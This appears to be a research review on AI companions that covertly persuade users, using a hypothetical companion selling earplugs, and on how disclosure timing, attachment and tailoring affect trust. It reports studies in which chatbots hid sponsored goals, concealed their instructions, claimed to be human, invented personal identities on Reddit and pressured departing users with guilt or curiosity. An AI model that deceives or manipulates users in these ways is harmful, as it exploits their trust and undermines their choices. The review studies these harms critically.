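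A test of disclosure needs a concentrated persuasion attempt because slow persuasion may be too weak to study. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) describes a field experiment with 3,160 people, some of whom used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Over eight weeks, the chatbot moved their attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation. If a notice halved the covert effect, a study would need more than 50,000 people per group to detect the difference.

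All the persuading companions would have the same hidden instructions, including an order to conceal them, and a real sponsor, so that every possible notice was true. The researchers would then build each notice from up to five lines:

- **Payment:** a sponsor pays for this conversation.
- **Slant:** the companion may leave out or undersell the alternatives.
- **Goal:** the companion has instructions to persuade you of this, or to sell you this.
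- **Quotation:** the wording of those instructions.
- **Concealment:** the companion also has orders not to tell you.

The last two make sense only if the notice also names the goal, which leaves 20 possible notices, including a blank one. Half of the participants would get a notice that names the goal. All notices would stay visible for the same minimum time, and participants would later answer a question about what they remembered.

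The companion would argue for a policy with half of the participants and recommend a product to the other half, who could buy it with a $20 allowance or keep the money. In the policy half, some people would get a topic they already had a firm view on, and others would get one they had no firm view on. In the product half, some would get a type of product for which they had a favourite brand, and others would get one for which they had no favourite. A further group would talk to a companion with no instruction to persuade, as a baseline.

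| If this explains the gap | The experiment should find |
|---|---|
| Naming the goal | The goal line reduces both purchases and opinion change, and the payment line does little |
| Quoting the instructions | The goal line does little until the quotation joins it |
| The order to conceal | The goal line does little until the concealment line joins it |
| Explaining the slant | The slant line works even when the notice names no goal |
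| Opinion or product | The same lines reduce opinion change but not purchases |
| Prior views | The lines work only for people with a firm view or a favourite brand |
| Uptake | The lines work equally well in both tasks among people who remember them |

Suppose the attempt moves people by 0.36 standard deviations and the goal line halves that. Detecting the 0.18 difference with the usual 80% chance of success takes about

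(2 × 2.8 / 0.18)² ≈ 970 people.

Testing whether the line works for opinions but not for purchases would take about 3,900 people, four times as many as measuring a single difference, because it means comparing the line's effect on opinions with its effect on purchases. The baseline group adds 1,000, so the experiment would need about 4,900 people, roughly 50% more than the field experiment recruited.

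The main outcomes would be the purchase and the change in opinion. Participants would answer separate questions about whether the companion is honest, whether it acts in their interest and how much they enjoy its company. They would also report how much they argued back and whether they felt the companion threatened their freedom to choose. For two more weeks, the researchers would record how often participants opened the app and how much they still confided in it, which none of the one-session experiments could measure.

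## Whether it matters if users learn before or after they were persuaded

Ines could find out about the earplug commission on the evening Juno first mentions earplugs, or a month after she bought them. If she finds out that evening, she can look for flaws in what Juno tells her, ask about other brands or close the app. If she finds out a month after buying them, it is too late to resist the message. She can stop using the earplugs, but mostly she has to decide how to interpret the past month.

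The evidence on warnings fits this distinction. The distraction experiments that Wood and Quinn reviewed suggest that a warning works by letting people argue back while the message is arriving. A warning can also work after the conversation has started. Smith and colleagues showed their notice only after the chatbot's third reply, and it removed most of the shift in people's beliefs. The effect of finding out seems to depend on whether people can still argue or choose differently.

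Someone who finds out later has a harder time correcting for the persuasion. Ines would have to work out which of her opinions came from Juno and what she would think without it, and she may remember only the conclusion and not the arguments. If the earplugs work, there may be nothing to correct. Finding out late could therefore leave most of the persuasive effect in place and still damage trust more than a warning would have.

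### Why a late discovery looks like dishonesty

Trust in a companion builds up from many small pieces of evidence, and a discovery can cancel them all at once. Suppose, with invented figures, that Ines starts out undecided about whether Juno's operator built it for her benefit. Suppose also that a kind message is 1.1 times as likely from a companion built for her benefit as from one with another purpose. One kind message hardly changes her mind. After 20 evenings, if she treats each as separate evidence, her odds that Juno is on her side have risen to

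1.1²⁰ ≈ 6.7 to 1,

or an 87% chance. Then she learns that Juno sympathises in order to sell. A selling companion would have been just as kind on every one of those evenings, so each ratio falls from 1.1 to 1 and she is back at even odds. She hasn't yet counted the commission itself, or the fact that the company hid it. Had she known from the start, she would never have built up that trust and would have less to lose.

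Researchers who study broken trust separate breaches of competence from breaches of integrity. If Juno recommends useless earplugs because it misread the reviews, that is a breach of competence. If it recommends them because someone paid, and the operator didn't disclose the payment, that is a breach of integrity. The commission is a conflict of interest even if Ines hears about it on the first evening, but if she hears about it on the thirtieth, the operator has also failed to mention it on 29 earlier evenings.

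People tend to judge failures of skill and failures of honesty differently. Playing a difficult sonata well once is good evidence of skill, because it can't be done by accident, and a bad performance later doesn't cancel it. Bad evidence counts for more when people judge honesty. Dishonest people tell the truth most of the time, so a month of true statements proves little, while one deliberate deception is good evidence of dishonesty. This may partly explain why credibility fell so much further in the sponsorship studies when the notice came after the content.

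### Readers who learned about the sponsored books afterwards

At the end of the book-shopping experiment, after participants had chosen between their book and a dollar, Salvi and colleagues explained what the experiment was about, showed them which books were sponsored and let them choose again. The researchers had predicted that participants would stick to their first choice.

| Group | Kept the book at first | Change after the debriefing (points) | Gave up the book for the dollar | Gave up the dollar for the book |
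|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 33.1% | −1.2 | 10 people | 5 people |
| Neutral chat | 30.3% | −3.2 | 14 | 1 |
| Unlabelled persuasion | 37.6% | −5.2 | 26 | 5 |
| Labelled persuasion | 38.7% | −5.0 | 23 | 3 |
| Subtle persuasion | 38.2% | −5.2 | 24 | 3 |

About 460 people in the three persuasion groups kept their book at first. After the debriefing, 73 of them switched to the dollar, while 11 others switched from the dollar to the book. The number keeping the book therefore fell by 62, or about one in seven. Among people who had used an ordinary search, the change was small enough to be due to chance.

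Salvi and colleagues conclude that people mostly stood by the choices they were persuaded to make, even when they knew how the persuasion had worked. They also conclude that the trust people form in conversation may be unusually fragile once they learn of a commercial motive.

The evidence for the second conclusion is weaker. Far more people in the persuasion groups than in the search group had picked a sponsored book, so more of them learned that the debriefing was about their own book. That alone could produce a bigger drop, even if people felt the same about a chatbot as about a search page. The neutral chat is a fairer comparison because its users had picked sponsored books only slightly more often than people who searched. The drop after neutral chat was 2 points larger than after search, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

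More surprisingly, almost as many people changed their minds in the labelled group, who had seen the warning and the labels, as in the groups that knew nothing. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people learned much more from the debriefing than from the labels, because it presented the whole exercise as a study of manipulation by AI. If so, a warning prevents a later shock only if it covers what people will later find out. If an operator labelled the earplugs "Sponsored" but didn't explain why Juno is so sympathetic, Ines would still have that to find out.

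However, the comparison is imprecise. If the two groups are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the warning's effect runs from making the drop 3.9 points smaller to making it 3.5 points larger. The experiment could therefore have missed a sizable benefit from the warning.

The choice between a book and a dollar is also only a rough measure of trust. About six in ten people had already taken the dollar, so they had no book to give up in protest. Salvi and colleagues attribute the switching to reactance, but people may also have switched because they no longer believed the chatbot's praise, or because being asked to choose again made them reconsider. No group chose twice without a debriefing in between, so the experiment can't separate these explanations. Switching was also free, whereas Ines would have to throw away earplugs she had paid for and perhaps grown used to.

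### A month with a companion called Day

The readers had known their chatbot for a few minutes. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) asked 22 adults to chat with a companion called Day over about a month, and then showed them what it had been trying to do.

The researchers found participants by snowball sampling, in which early recruits bring in people they know. The average age was 24, and many were students or recent graduates. The researchers asked for eight five-minute sessions, but people spent 3.4 hours chatting on average. Participants had consented to talk to an AI that imitates human behaviour, but they did not know that it had a plan for each conversation.

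Before every session, one AI model read the person's whole chat history and wrote a plan for the conversation. The plan contained a psychological profile, advice on how to talk to this person, memories to bring up and several goals. A second model then wrote Day's replies using the plan. In some weeks the plans included instructions to dig deeper into subjects the person had already raised, and in others to look for new ones. Eighteen of the 22 people experienced both approaches.

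One participant had told Day that she disliked coffee but drank it daily as a "liquid responsibility". Day's goals for her next conversation included exploring what this ritual meant to her and linking it to her ambitions and anxieties. Its notes described her jokes about her own failings as a way to invite support, and recommended responding with gentle validation.

Day also had a mild form of one of Juno's possible goals, which was to make sessions longer. Day's instructions were to notice when a user was losing interest and "bring them back in". If someone gave a one-word answer, it was supposed to reply with something like "C'mon, that's it?" The researchers had their own reason to want people to open up, because they also used the chats in a separate study of participants' values.

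The reveal came in a 40-minute interview. Participants first went through their own chat history and pointed out moments that interested them. Next they read extracts from other people's chats with Day. Finally the interviewer showed them their profile, Day's advice to itself, the stored memories and the goals.

Half of the participants had already felt at times that Day "had its own agenda", mainly because it asked so many questions. But the details were still new to them, and one said, "I had no clue Day would have conversational goals." The counts below overlap because one person could react in several ways.

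| Reaction | Participants (of 22) |
|---|---|
| Saw Day's apparent intentions differently after the reveal | 22 |
| Still felt that Day had adapted to them in a meaningful way | 16 |
| Wanted to set limits on what Day did | 12 |
| Looked back more critically at moments when Day had seemed to learn about them | 11 |
| Reconsidered how they had changed their own behaviour to influence Day | 3 |

These reactions are good examples of the change of meaning that Friestad and Wright described, and they extended to weeks of earlier messages. One person had believed that Day noticed their reluctance to go deeper and respected it, but Day was following a plan that never went deeper with anyone. After learning this, the person no longer saw the old messages as considerate.

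Participants varied widely in how much they minded. At one extreme, a participant concluded that "Day was the mastermind of our conversation". At the other, someone said it didn't matter at all, because you can use a vacuum cleaner without knowing how it works. A third participant was glad of the design because it had kept Day from being dull, but would rather not have known about it, for fear of constantly looking for "hooks" in later chats.

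The participant who called Day a mastermind had felt pushed by its questions during the month. She also said seeing its strategy would have helped her organise the conversation. Her complaint was partly that she had found out too late to use the information.

Many of the 12 who wanted limits asked for ordinary things, such as being able to tell Day to "stop digging so deep on days I'm tired". Yun and colleagues propose "translucent design", which lets users see the companion's current strategy when they want to and change it immediately. This suits both the people who wanted to know and those who didn't. But users have to ask, and those who suspect nothing have no reason to. In Tang and colleagues' advertising experiment, hardly anyone clicked the link that explained the ads.

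Participants expressed distrust most clearly when Day pretended to be human. Its instructions required it to deny being an AI and described it as having a body, so it talked about making coffee and eating lunch. Five people objected to this. One said that an AI shouldn't pretend to be a real person and that "I personally would distrust it". They already knew Day was an AI, so the pretence misled nobody, but they could tell that its claims were false. The plans had involved no such obvious lie. With so few people this is only weak evidence, but it fits the idea that trust suffers most when users can see a breach of integrity.

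The study is limited as evidence about timing. Nobody saw Day's plans at the start, so it can't compare early with late discovery. The counts record how people reinterpreted Day, not how many trusted it less. The people who built Day also ran the study, which may have made participants more polite. Most importantly, Day's goals were conversational. Nobody lost money or changed a vote, and no sponsor profited from the coffee ritual. Ines would have more to resent, but Juno, unlike Day, doesn't claim to eat lunch, and that pretence probably caused some of the disenchantment with Day.

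### Suspicion without a reveal

Users may also come to suspect a persuasive goal slowly, without anyone telling them. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, participants used a chatbot for four weeks before it began arguing against their position on basic income. During that time, their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 out of 5. The chatbot could then raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and 40% of the people assigned to the persuading version never encountered any persuasion.

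Even so, by the end these users were slightly more likely than users of the ordinary chatbot to feel that their chatbot was trying to persuade them (by 0.13 standard deviations) and that it was biased (0.12). They were also slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 each). Their trust was no lower, at 0.03 standard deviations higher with an interval from −0.04 to 0.09. They sent about as many messages as everyone else, but the researchers paid participants for each week in which they held ten conversations, so this is weak evidence of how much they would use the chatbot by choice.

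The four differences were only just statistically significant, so the true differences may be smaller. Participants had also agreed at the outset that they might see persuasive content, which amounts to a weak warning. Still, a vague suspicion seems to make people slightly more willing to leave without changing what they say about trust. They have noticed a slant but haven't discovered that anyone was hiding it. An operator that looked only at usage would see nothing wrong until something confirmed users' suspicion.

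### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

The best-known case of people learning only afterward that AI had tried to persuade them happened on r/changemyview, a public Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. University of Zurich researchers ran AI accounts there from November 2024 to March 2025. The forum had 3.8 million members (Ho, 2025). Members award a "delta" to comments that change their minds.

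*How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed the archive the moderators later released, with 1,532 comments from 33 accounts. For each post, the software drafted 16 replies, an AI judge picked the best and the account published it after a random delay. Some replies drew on another model's guesses about the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their posting history. According to Willison's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*, researchers reviewed the comments for harmful content before posting them.

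Many of the accounts used invented personal histories in their arguments. Jaidka and Ahmed found a first-person claim to an identity or experience in 43% of the comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter among the invented identities.

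The researchers wrote to the moderators on March 17, 2025, after the experiment had finished, and described the message as "part of a disclosure step" in their study. The moderators told the members on April 26. By then, some people had read a bot's argument five months earlier and may have changed their opinion because of it. They learned at the same time that their partner was an AI, that its personal story was false, and that researchers had been measuring how well it could persuade.

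Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reports that the moderators called this "psychological manipulation". Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' actions "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The company also announced formal legal demands against the researchers. The university stood by its approval of the study, though the principal investigator received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The draft paper stopped being publicly available.

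Jaidka and Ahmed report that complaints from moderators and users centred on hidden automation, invented identities and profiling without consent. Trying to change people's minds was hardly an offence in itself, since the forum exists for that purpose. This supports the view that people mind concealment more than persuasion. The researchers who ran the experiment disclosed it themselves and still drew these complaints, which suggests that people give little credit for disclosure after the persuasion is over.

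The case provides less evidence about whether discovery undoes persuasion, because members' anger doesn't show whether those who had awarded deltas went back to their old opinions. Members also judged the researchers by the rules of research, which require consent, and might expect less of a company. And they had exchanged only a few comments with a stranger, while users of an AI companion may have months of friendly conversation to reinterpret.

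### Repairing trust after a discovery

Once Ines finds out, the operator could apologise, deny it or change its behaviour. Experiments on trust between people suggest that what works depends on the kind of breach.

Kim, Ferrin and colleagues (2004), in *Removing the Shadow of Suspicion*, showed people a recorded interview in which an applicant for an accounting job was accused over an incorrect tax return. In one version the applicant was accused of not knowing the rules, and in another of breaking them on purpose. An apology repaired trust better than a denial when the accusation was about competence, but a denial worked better when it was about integrity. Apologizing for a mistake suggests that the person will learn from it, while apologizing for a deliberate deception confirms that the person is willing to deceive. But a denial helped only while it was believable, and if evidence of guilt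 emerged later, it was worse than an apology.

If a companion had a hidden goal, neither an apology nor a denial looks promising for its operator. An apology admits the deception. A denial is risky when the goal is written in a system prompt, because an employee or a court case could expose it. The operator's best remaining option may be to present the breach as a failure of competence, for example by saying "our training had side effects we didn't intend". That could be true if the goal came from rewarding long conversations, but it would be hard to believe if the companion had been instructed to hide the commission.

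Consistently good behaviour can also rebuild trust, but deception limits the recovery. *Promises and Lies* (Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow, 2006) reports an experiment in which people repeatedly decided whether to entrust money to a partner who had treated them badly at first. Trust recovered when the partner then behaved well for several rounds. If the partner had also lied to them, trust never fully recovered, even after an apology, a promise and the same run of good behaviour.

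These were short experiments about people, and users may not hold a chatbot to the same standard. They may blame the company and forgive the companion, as members of the Reddit forum directed their anger at the researchers rather than the software. Players in the money game could also see in every round whether their partner had returned the money. But if Juno recommends nothing for a month, Ines can't tell whether the operator has removed the instruction or is waiting for a better moment. She would need some way to check, such as published instructions, an outside audit or the kind of controls that Day's users asked for, before good behaviour could count as evidence.

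## Whether attachment to a companion softens or deepens the reaction

Most of the people in these experiments had known their chatbot for minutes, but Ines has been talking to Juno for months. Her attachment could soften the news of the earplug commission, because people often excuse in a friend what they would hold against a stranger. She could also blame the company that runs Juno. But attachment could also make the news feel like a betrayal. A shopper who learns that a shop's chatbot earns commission loses a source of advice, while Ines would have to wonder whether the sympathy she came back for each evening was real.

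The two predictions are easy to confuse because attached users start with more trust. Suppose, with invented figures on a seven-point scale, that the news lowers a casual user's trust from 4 to 3.5 and Ines's from 6.5 to 5. Ines has lost three times as much trust but still trusts Juno more than the casual user does. A survey taken only after the news would make attachment look protective. To test the predictions, researchers have to compare how far trust falls. They also have to measure trust separately from continued use, since Ines could keep using a companion she no longer believes.

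### Followers who feel close to an influencer

The closest controlled evidence comes from research on parasocial relationships, the bonds people feel with figures who don't return them in the ordinary way. Sundermann and Munnukka (2022), in *Hope You’re Not Totally Commercial!*, showed 396 women an Instagram post in which a German lifestyle influencer promoted a watch. Half first read that they had followed her for a long time and felt they belonged with her, while the others read that they had never seen her before. In each half, some saw the post with the labels "#advertisement" and "paid partnership", and some without.

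The researchers then estimated how strongly recognising the advertising was associated with three outcomes, and whether the bond changed that association. In the table, −0.119 means that women one standard deviation higher on recognition scored, on average, 0.119 standard deviations lower on the outcome.

| Outcome | Link with recognising the advertising | How the bond changed the link |
|---|---|---|
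| Visiting the watch brand's website | −0.119 | +0.133 |
| Intention to buy | −0.183 | −0.014 (could be chance) |
| Attitude to the brand | −0.131 | −0.013 (could be chance) |

The bond softened the reaction on only one of the three. Because half the women were in each group, those with the bond were about one standard deviation above the average on it and those without were about one below. For website visits, the link was therefore roughly

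−0.119 + 0.133 ≈ 0.01 with the bond, and −0.119 − 0.133 ≈ −0.25 without it.

Recognising the advertising put off strangers but made almost no difference to women who imagined being long-standing followers. However, the imagined followers were no more forgiving than strangers about buying the watch or liking the brand. The website measure also counted women who only said they would visit later, and this group outnumbered those who said they had visited.

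This is weak support for buffering, for two further reasons. The labels barely changed recognition (6.32 out of 7 with them and 5.95 without), so the results depend mostly on how much each woman noticed the advertising on her own. The bond also came from a few flattering sentences. The bond raised the influencer's credibility and recognising the advertising lowered it, but Sundermann and Munnukka did not test whether credibility fell less among women with the bond, which is the comparison that matters most for trust.

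Other evidence points the opposite way. MediaCat's *Study* reports a survey of 303 American Instagram users in which more commercial content from influencers was associated with weaker parasocial bonds. Both findings could be true if a bond helps followers overlook one paid post but each paid post slightly weakens the bond. The survey can't show whether paid posts weaken bonds, because followers who already feel distant may also be quicker to see an influencer as commercial.

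### Three weeks with a recipe assistant

Unlike an influencer, a companion answers back. In *Persuasion at First Sight?*, Ischen, Araujo and colleagues (2024) followed 242 people who used a text-based assistant for 15 weekdays. It greeted them, asked what they felt like eating and suggested a recipe. On days 5, 10 and 15 it also recommended a lemonade from the brand Belvoir, and participants then answered trust questions about whether the assistant was competent, put their interests first and gave unbiased recommendations.

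Trust hardly changed, at 4.76, 4.74 and 4.81 out of 7, while attitudes to the brand rose from 4.55 to 4.91. Participants who trusted the assistant more than usual on day 10 also liked the brand more than usual on day 15. This link did not appear between days 5 and 10, and trust never predicted a later rise in intention to buy.

Repeated promotion therefore doesn't seem to reduce trust by itself, at least when it is friendly and rare. Trust may even have helped the brand a little. But every participant got the lemonade recommendations, so people may have come to like the brand because they kept seeing its name. More importantly for Ines, nobody told participants during the three weeks that the assistant had a persuasive goal. Ischen and colleagues explained at the end that the brand was there only for the experiment, and did not measure trust again afterwards.

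### Companions that answer a goodbye with pressure

The most detailed evidence from companion apps concerns what happens when a user tries to leave. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* audited six apps. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanging four pairs of messages with a companion and then sending a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two researchers sorted the replies by hand.

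Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies were manipulative. The share was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a wellness companion run by a public benefit corporation, gave no manipulative replies out of 200. The most common tactic was suggesting that the user was leaving too soon. Others included claiming to suffer if the user left and hinting at something the user would miss.

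These replies came after only a few messages, so they did not depend on a long relationship. The audit doesn't show whether they resulted from operators' instructions or from training. On Character.ai, users create the characters and may have made some clingy on purpose.

The researchers then tested the tactics on people. In one experiment, 1,161 adults chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then said goodbye. Jessie answered with either a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies, and participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 other people only read a short exchange with one of these replies or a neutral one. They imagined using the app and rated their reactions out of 100.

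| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app | Company's liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly or neutral farewell | 0.23 | 45.6 | 58.0 |
| Hints at "one more thing" to say | 3.60 | 43.0* | 63.8* |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 47.9* | 65.8 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 60.2 | 60.7* |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 0.93 | 70.0 | 75.7 |
| Grabs the user's arm in the story | 1.59 | 73.8 | 76.0 |

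An asterisk marks a rating that was not distinguishable from the neutral farewell. All five tactics increased the number of messages.

The largest increase reported in the paper was up to 14 times, a ratio that is so high because hardly anyone answered a friendly farewell. In absolute terms, the hint at one more thing led to about three extra messages and 80 extra seconds.

Curiosity and anger explained the extra messages better than guilt or enjoyment did. Curiosity accounted for part of the hint's effect. Under every tactic, angrier people sent more messages and wrote more words but did not stay longer, which would fit people sending a quick complaint as they left. Participants rated their feelings only after the conversation, so the evidence that curiosity and anger caused the extra messages is correlational. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people replied to a manipulative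 farewell. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and 43% were polite about it.

A tactic can therefore keep users messaging and still do damage. Grabbing the user's arm produced seven times as many messages as a friendly farewell, but it also made readers much keener to quit the app, warn others about it and hold the company liable. An operator that counted only messages would record this as a success. Neither experiment measured trust, and the messages and reactions came from different people, but of all the results in the table, the readers' reactions best fit a loss of trust.

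The hint was the exception. Readers rated it as more manipulative than the neutral farewell, but they were no more inclined to leave or complain. People can apparently recognise a mild tactic without holding it against the company, so the hint is the most attractive of the five for an operator that wants longer sessions, though "Tell me about last night" is even milder.

A third experiment came closest to testing attachment. It varied whether people chatted for 5 or 15 minutes before the goodbye, and the hint worked equally well after both. But ten more minutes is hardly enough to form a relationship, and the hint relies on curiosity, which doesn't require one. A plea such as "I need you" is a better test because it relies on the user caring. Among strangers, it was the least effective tactic, and one participant answered, "you're going to stop existing lol". Guilt usually arises between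 people who are already close, so the researchers had not expected it to play a part in such short chats, but an attached user might well feel it.

### Partners who noticed and stayed

Attached users did describe something like this when Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults for *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*. All 16 were or had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. They used general assistants such as ChatGPT as well as apps such as Character.AI and Replika.

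Their companions ended nearly every message with a question, acted jealous, and steered conversations towards sex after users had objected. One woman said her companion kept asking, from the moment she woke up, whether she really loved him, and she kept swearing that she did. Another had decided to delete Replika after her exams, but the farewell conversation "made me second-guess everything". A man who wanted to quit the app Kindroid went back because his companions' animated faces seemed so alive.

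Ten of the 16 relationships were continuing and six had ended. Eight of the ten had lasted more than six months, whereas five of the six had ended sooner. This doesn't establish that attachment kept people there, because a relationship that ends early is bound to be short. Chen and Hiniker also don't link most of the endings to the tactics. The woman with the exams left because she no longer felt she needed support.

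In one case the tactic clearly drove the user away. A Character.AI companion insulted a woman and told her what not to wear to a party. When she tried to end the relationship, it threatened suicide. She left, and she is now afraid to try another AI relationship.

Two others came to suspect a commercial motive and stayed. The woman whose companion kept asking about her love also received unprompted messages from him. She thought these "may partly be the platform trying to nudge me into chatting". Yet she felt he might be afraid of being ignored and could feel alive only while they talked. Another woman's companion would angrily block her during arguments. Winning him back used up her free messages, and then she had to pay. She also told the researchers that "he probably really did love me".

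These two cases closely fit the buffering prediction, since both women noticed what the platform gained but kept believing in the character. However, neither had seen proof, such as an instruction to start arguments, which would be harder to live with than a suspicion. People who felt betrayed and left may also have been less willing to spend an hour talking about it. Two people out of 16 show that attachment can survive this kind of suspicion, but not how often it does.

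### Whom users blame

Attached users who forgive the companion may blame someone else. Replika's users had to decide whom to blame in February 2023, after Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content. The company removed erotic roleplay worldwide without warning its users. Companions that had flirted for months now answered, "let's change the subject".

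De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, analysed 12,793 Reddit posts from that January and February. The daily number of negative posts rose from about 23 before the change to 141 after it. Software sorted the posts by emotion, and the researchers read 100 that it had classed as sad. In 60 of these, users were sad about changes in their companion, and 40 users wrote as if they had lost it altogether. Posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321, and anger and disgust often appeared alongside words about the company and what users had paid.

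Broadly, users grieved for the companion and were angry with the company. This split is an inference from the words they used, since the researchers did not count whom each post blamed. The split also wasn't complete, because "rejection" was among the terms most closely tied to negative emotions, of those the researchers checked, and it was the companion that had turned users down.

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, notes that users called the removal a "betrayal", a word that implies someone owed them something. In Lange's view, such relationships have a third party, the company, which can rewrite how the companion behaves but never has to answer for this in the conversation. The companion can't answer for it either. If Ines confronts Juno about the commission, Juno can produce an apology but can't give up the commission, so her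 complaint only makes sense if she takes it to the company.

Users of general assistants seem to reason similarly. Lee, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Lovers*, interviewed 13 people with AI companions, surveyed 43 and analysed about 42,000 posts and comments from a Reddit forum. Many had seen their companion change when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, or when the company tightened its safety rules. They described the companion as "censored" or "lobotomized", so they saw it as the company's victim. These disruptions rarely ended a relationship. Some people moved the companion to a rival's model, which suggests that a company can lose a user who is still attached to the companion.

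Stronger attachment did not make these changes hurt less. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) compares the posts about Replika with posts about the move to GPT-5. In both groups, users who called the chatbot an attachment partner were more likely to show signs of poor mental health and to long for the old version. De Freitas and colleagues likewise found that subscribers, who had invested more, mourned more when they felt the original companion had gone. On this evidence, attachment probably makes bad news more painful and leaving less likely, so each prediction could be right about a different outcome.

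### An update and a hidden goal

When an update removes a feature, users can remember the earlier companion and take its side against the company. Users who learn about a persuasive goal may have no earlier companion to defend. If Juno's operator added the commission last month, Ines could still decide that the company had tampered with Juno. But if the operator had trained Juno from the start to prolong sessions, there would never have been a Juno without that goal. Blaming the company should therefore protect the companion better when the goal was added later. Nobody seems to have tested this.

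One experiment by De Freitas and colleagues comes fairly close to a discovery of this kind. They asked 302 users of companion apps to imagine an update. One group read that nothing would change, another that the companion would understand language better, and a third that it could now talk to thousands of people at once and was "deeply in love with over 600 other users".

| Imagined update | Mourning (out of 100) | Sense that the original companion had gone (out of 100) |
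|---|---|---|
| No change | 13.9 | 18.4 |
| Better language skills | 21.4 | 45.7 |
| In love with 600 others | 40.0 | 57.2 |

The scenario changed what the companion's affection meant without making it colder or less attentive. That nearly tripled mourning compared with no change, even though participants agreed that the new version was more capable. Ines would face a similar problem, since "No wonder you're worn out" reads the same before and after she learns about the commission. The result is the best experimental support for the betrayal prediction among people who use companions. However, participants were imagining the news, the companion sold them nothing, and mourning is not distrust.

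The same researchers also tested a remedy. When 320 companion users imagined an update that made their companion cold, the option of restoring the old version cut mourning from 50.6 to 39.0. When the update changed nothing, the same option raised mourning from 8.5 to 16.2. The researchers suggest that the offer made people wonder whether something had changed. Similarly, if Juno's operator offered every user a version without sponsors, it might comfort those who already knew about the commission and alarm those who had never thought about it.

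### The experiment that is missing

In a direct test, researchers would take people who already have a relationship with a companion, tell a random half about its persuasive goal, and compare the two groups' trust. A brief search of preprints found no such experiment, though it could have missed one. The nearest studies each lack part of this design. Orchinik and Rand assigned warnings at random, but gave them before a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot. Participants in the month-long experiment by Kirk and colleagues had time to become attached, but the design did not include telling them about a persuasive goal. Yun and colleagues did reveal the hidden plans of a companion people had known for a month, but they told every participant, which left no uninformed group for comparison.

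Measuring attachment before the news would not be enough. Lonely people may become more attached and also have more reason to forgive, in which case loneliness could explain any difference. Researchers could get round this by also assigning attachment at random, as far as that is possible. Kirk and colleagues gave some participants a more relationship-seeking AI than others, and a new experiment could do the same for several weeks before half of each group learned of the goal. The result to look at would be

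(fall in trust with the relationship-seeking companion) − (fall in trust with the plainer one),

with each fall measured against people who had the same companion and received no news. A positive difference would support betrayal and a negative one buffering. Participants should rate the companion and the company separately, because a user who moves all the blame to the company would otherwise look like one who doesn't mind. The researchers would also need to keep the app running for some weeks afterwards without paying people to use it, so that staying was a choice.

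## Whether personal tailoring makes the discovery worse

Juno could recommend the same earplugs to every user, or it could tell Ines that they would block out the tourists upstairs, who kept her awake on Tuesday. The second message uses a complaint she made to Juno when she wanted sympathy. If she then learns about the commission, she also learns that Juno used her complaint to try to sell her earplugs.

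Tailoring could make the persuasion more effective, the discovery more hurtful, or both. Large experiments have measured how much tailoring adds to persuasion. It is less clear how people react when they learn about the tailoring, and much of the evidence on that comes from advertising.

### How much tailoring adds

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), the experiment that raised the most concern, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate topics such as school uniforms for about ten minutes. Each person argued an assigned side against either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. GPT-4 had instructions to use these details "astutely".

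The odds that people agreed more with their opponent afterwards were 81% higher against GPT-4 with personal details than against a human without them. That comparison changes both the opponent and the information. GPT-4 without the details had odds 22% higher than the human, which could be chance, so the details themselves account for

1.812 / 1.219 ≈ 1.49,

or 49% higher odds. Only about 150 people debated each version of GPT-4, and the 95% interval runs from −3% to +128%. The paper at first called this difference significant, but Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Author Correction*, found a calculation error and withdrew that conclusion.

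*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, gives a more precise answer. In it, 76,977 UK adults each talked to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. The study tailored conversations in three ways. The first put the participant's opinion and reasons for it in the model's instructions. The second trained the model on earlier conversations that included this information and nine facts about the participant, such as age and party. The third used a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade that person, based on all of this information.

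Tailoring increased persuasiveness by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no single tailoring method added more than one point. The table compares this with other ways of making a model more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in points | Effect without the change | Gain as a share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tailoring to the user | 0.43 | 8.5 | 5% |
| Ten times more computing power in training (predicted) | 1.59 | 10.6 | 15% |
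| Telling the model to rely on facts and evidence | 2.29 | 8.3 | 27% |
| Adding a reward model that picks persuasive replies (open-source models) | 2.32 | 7.3 | 32% |

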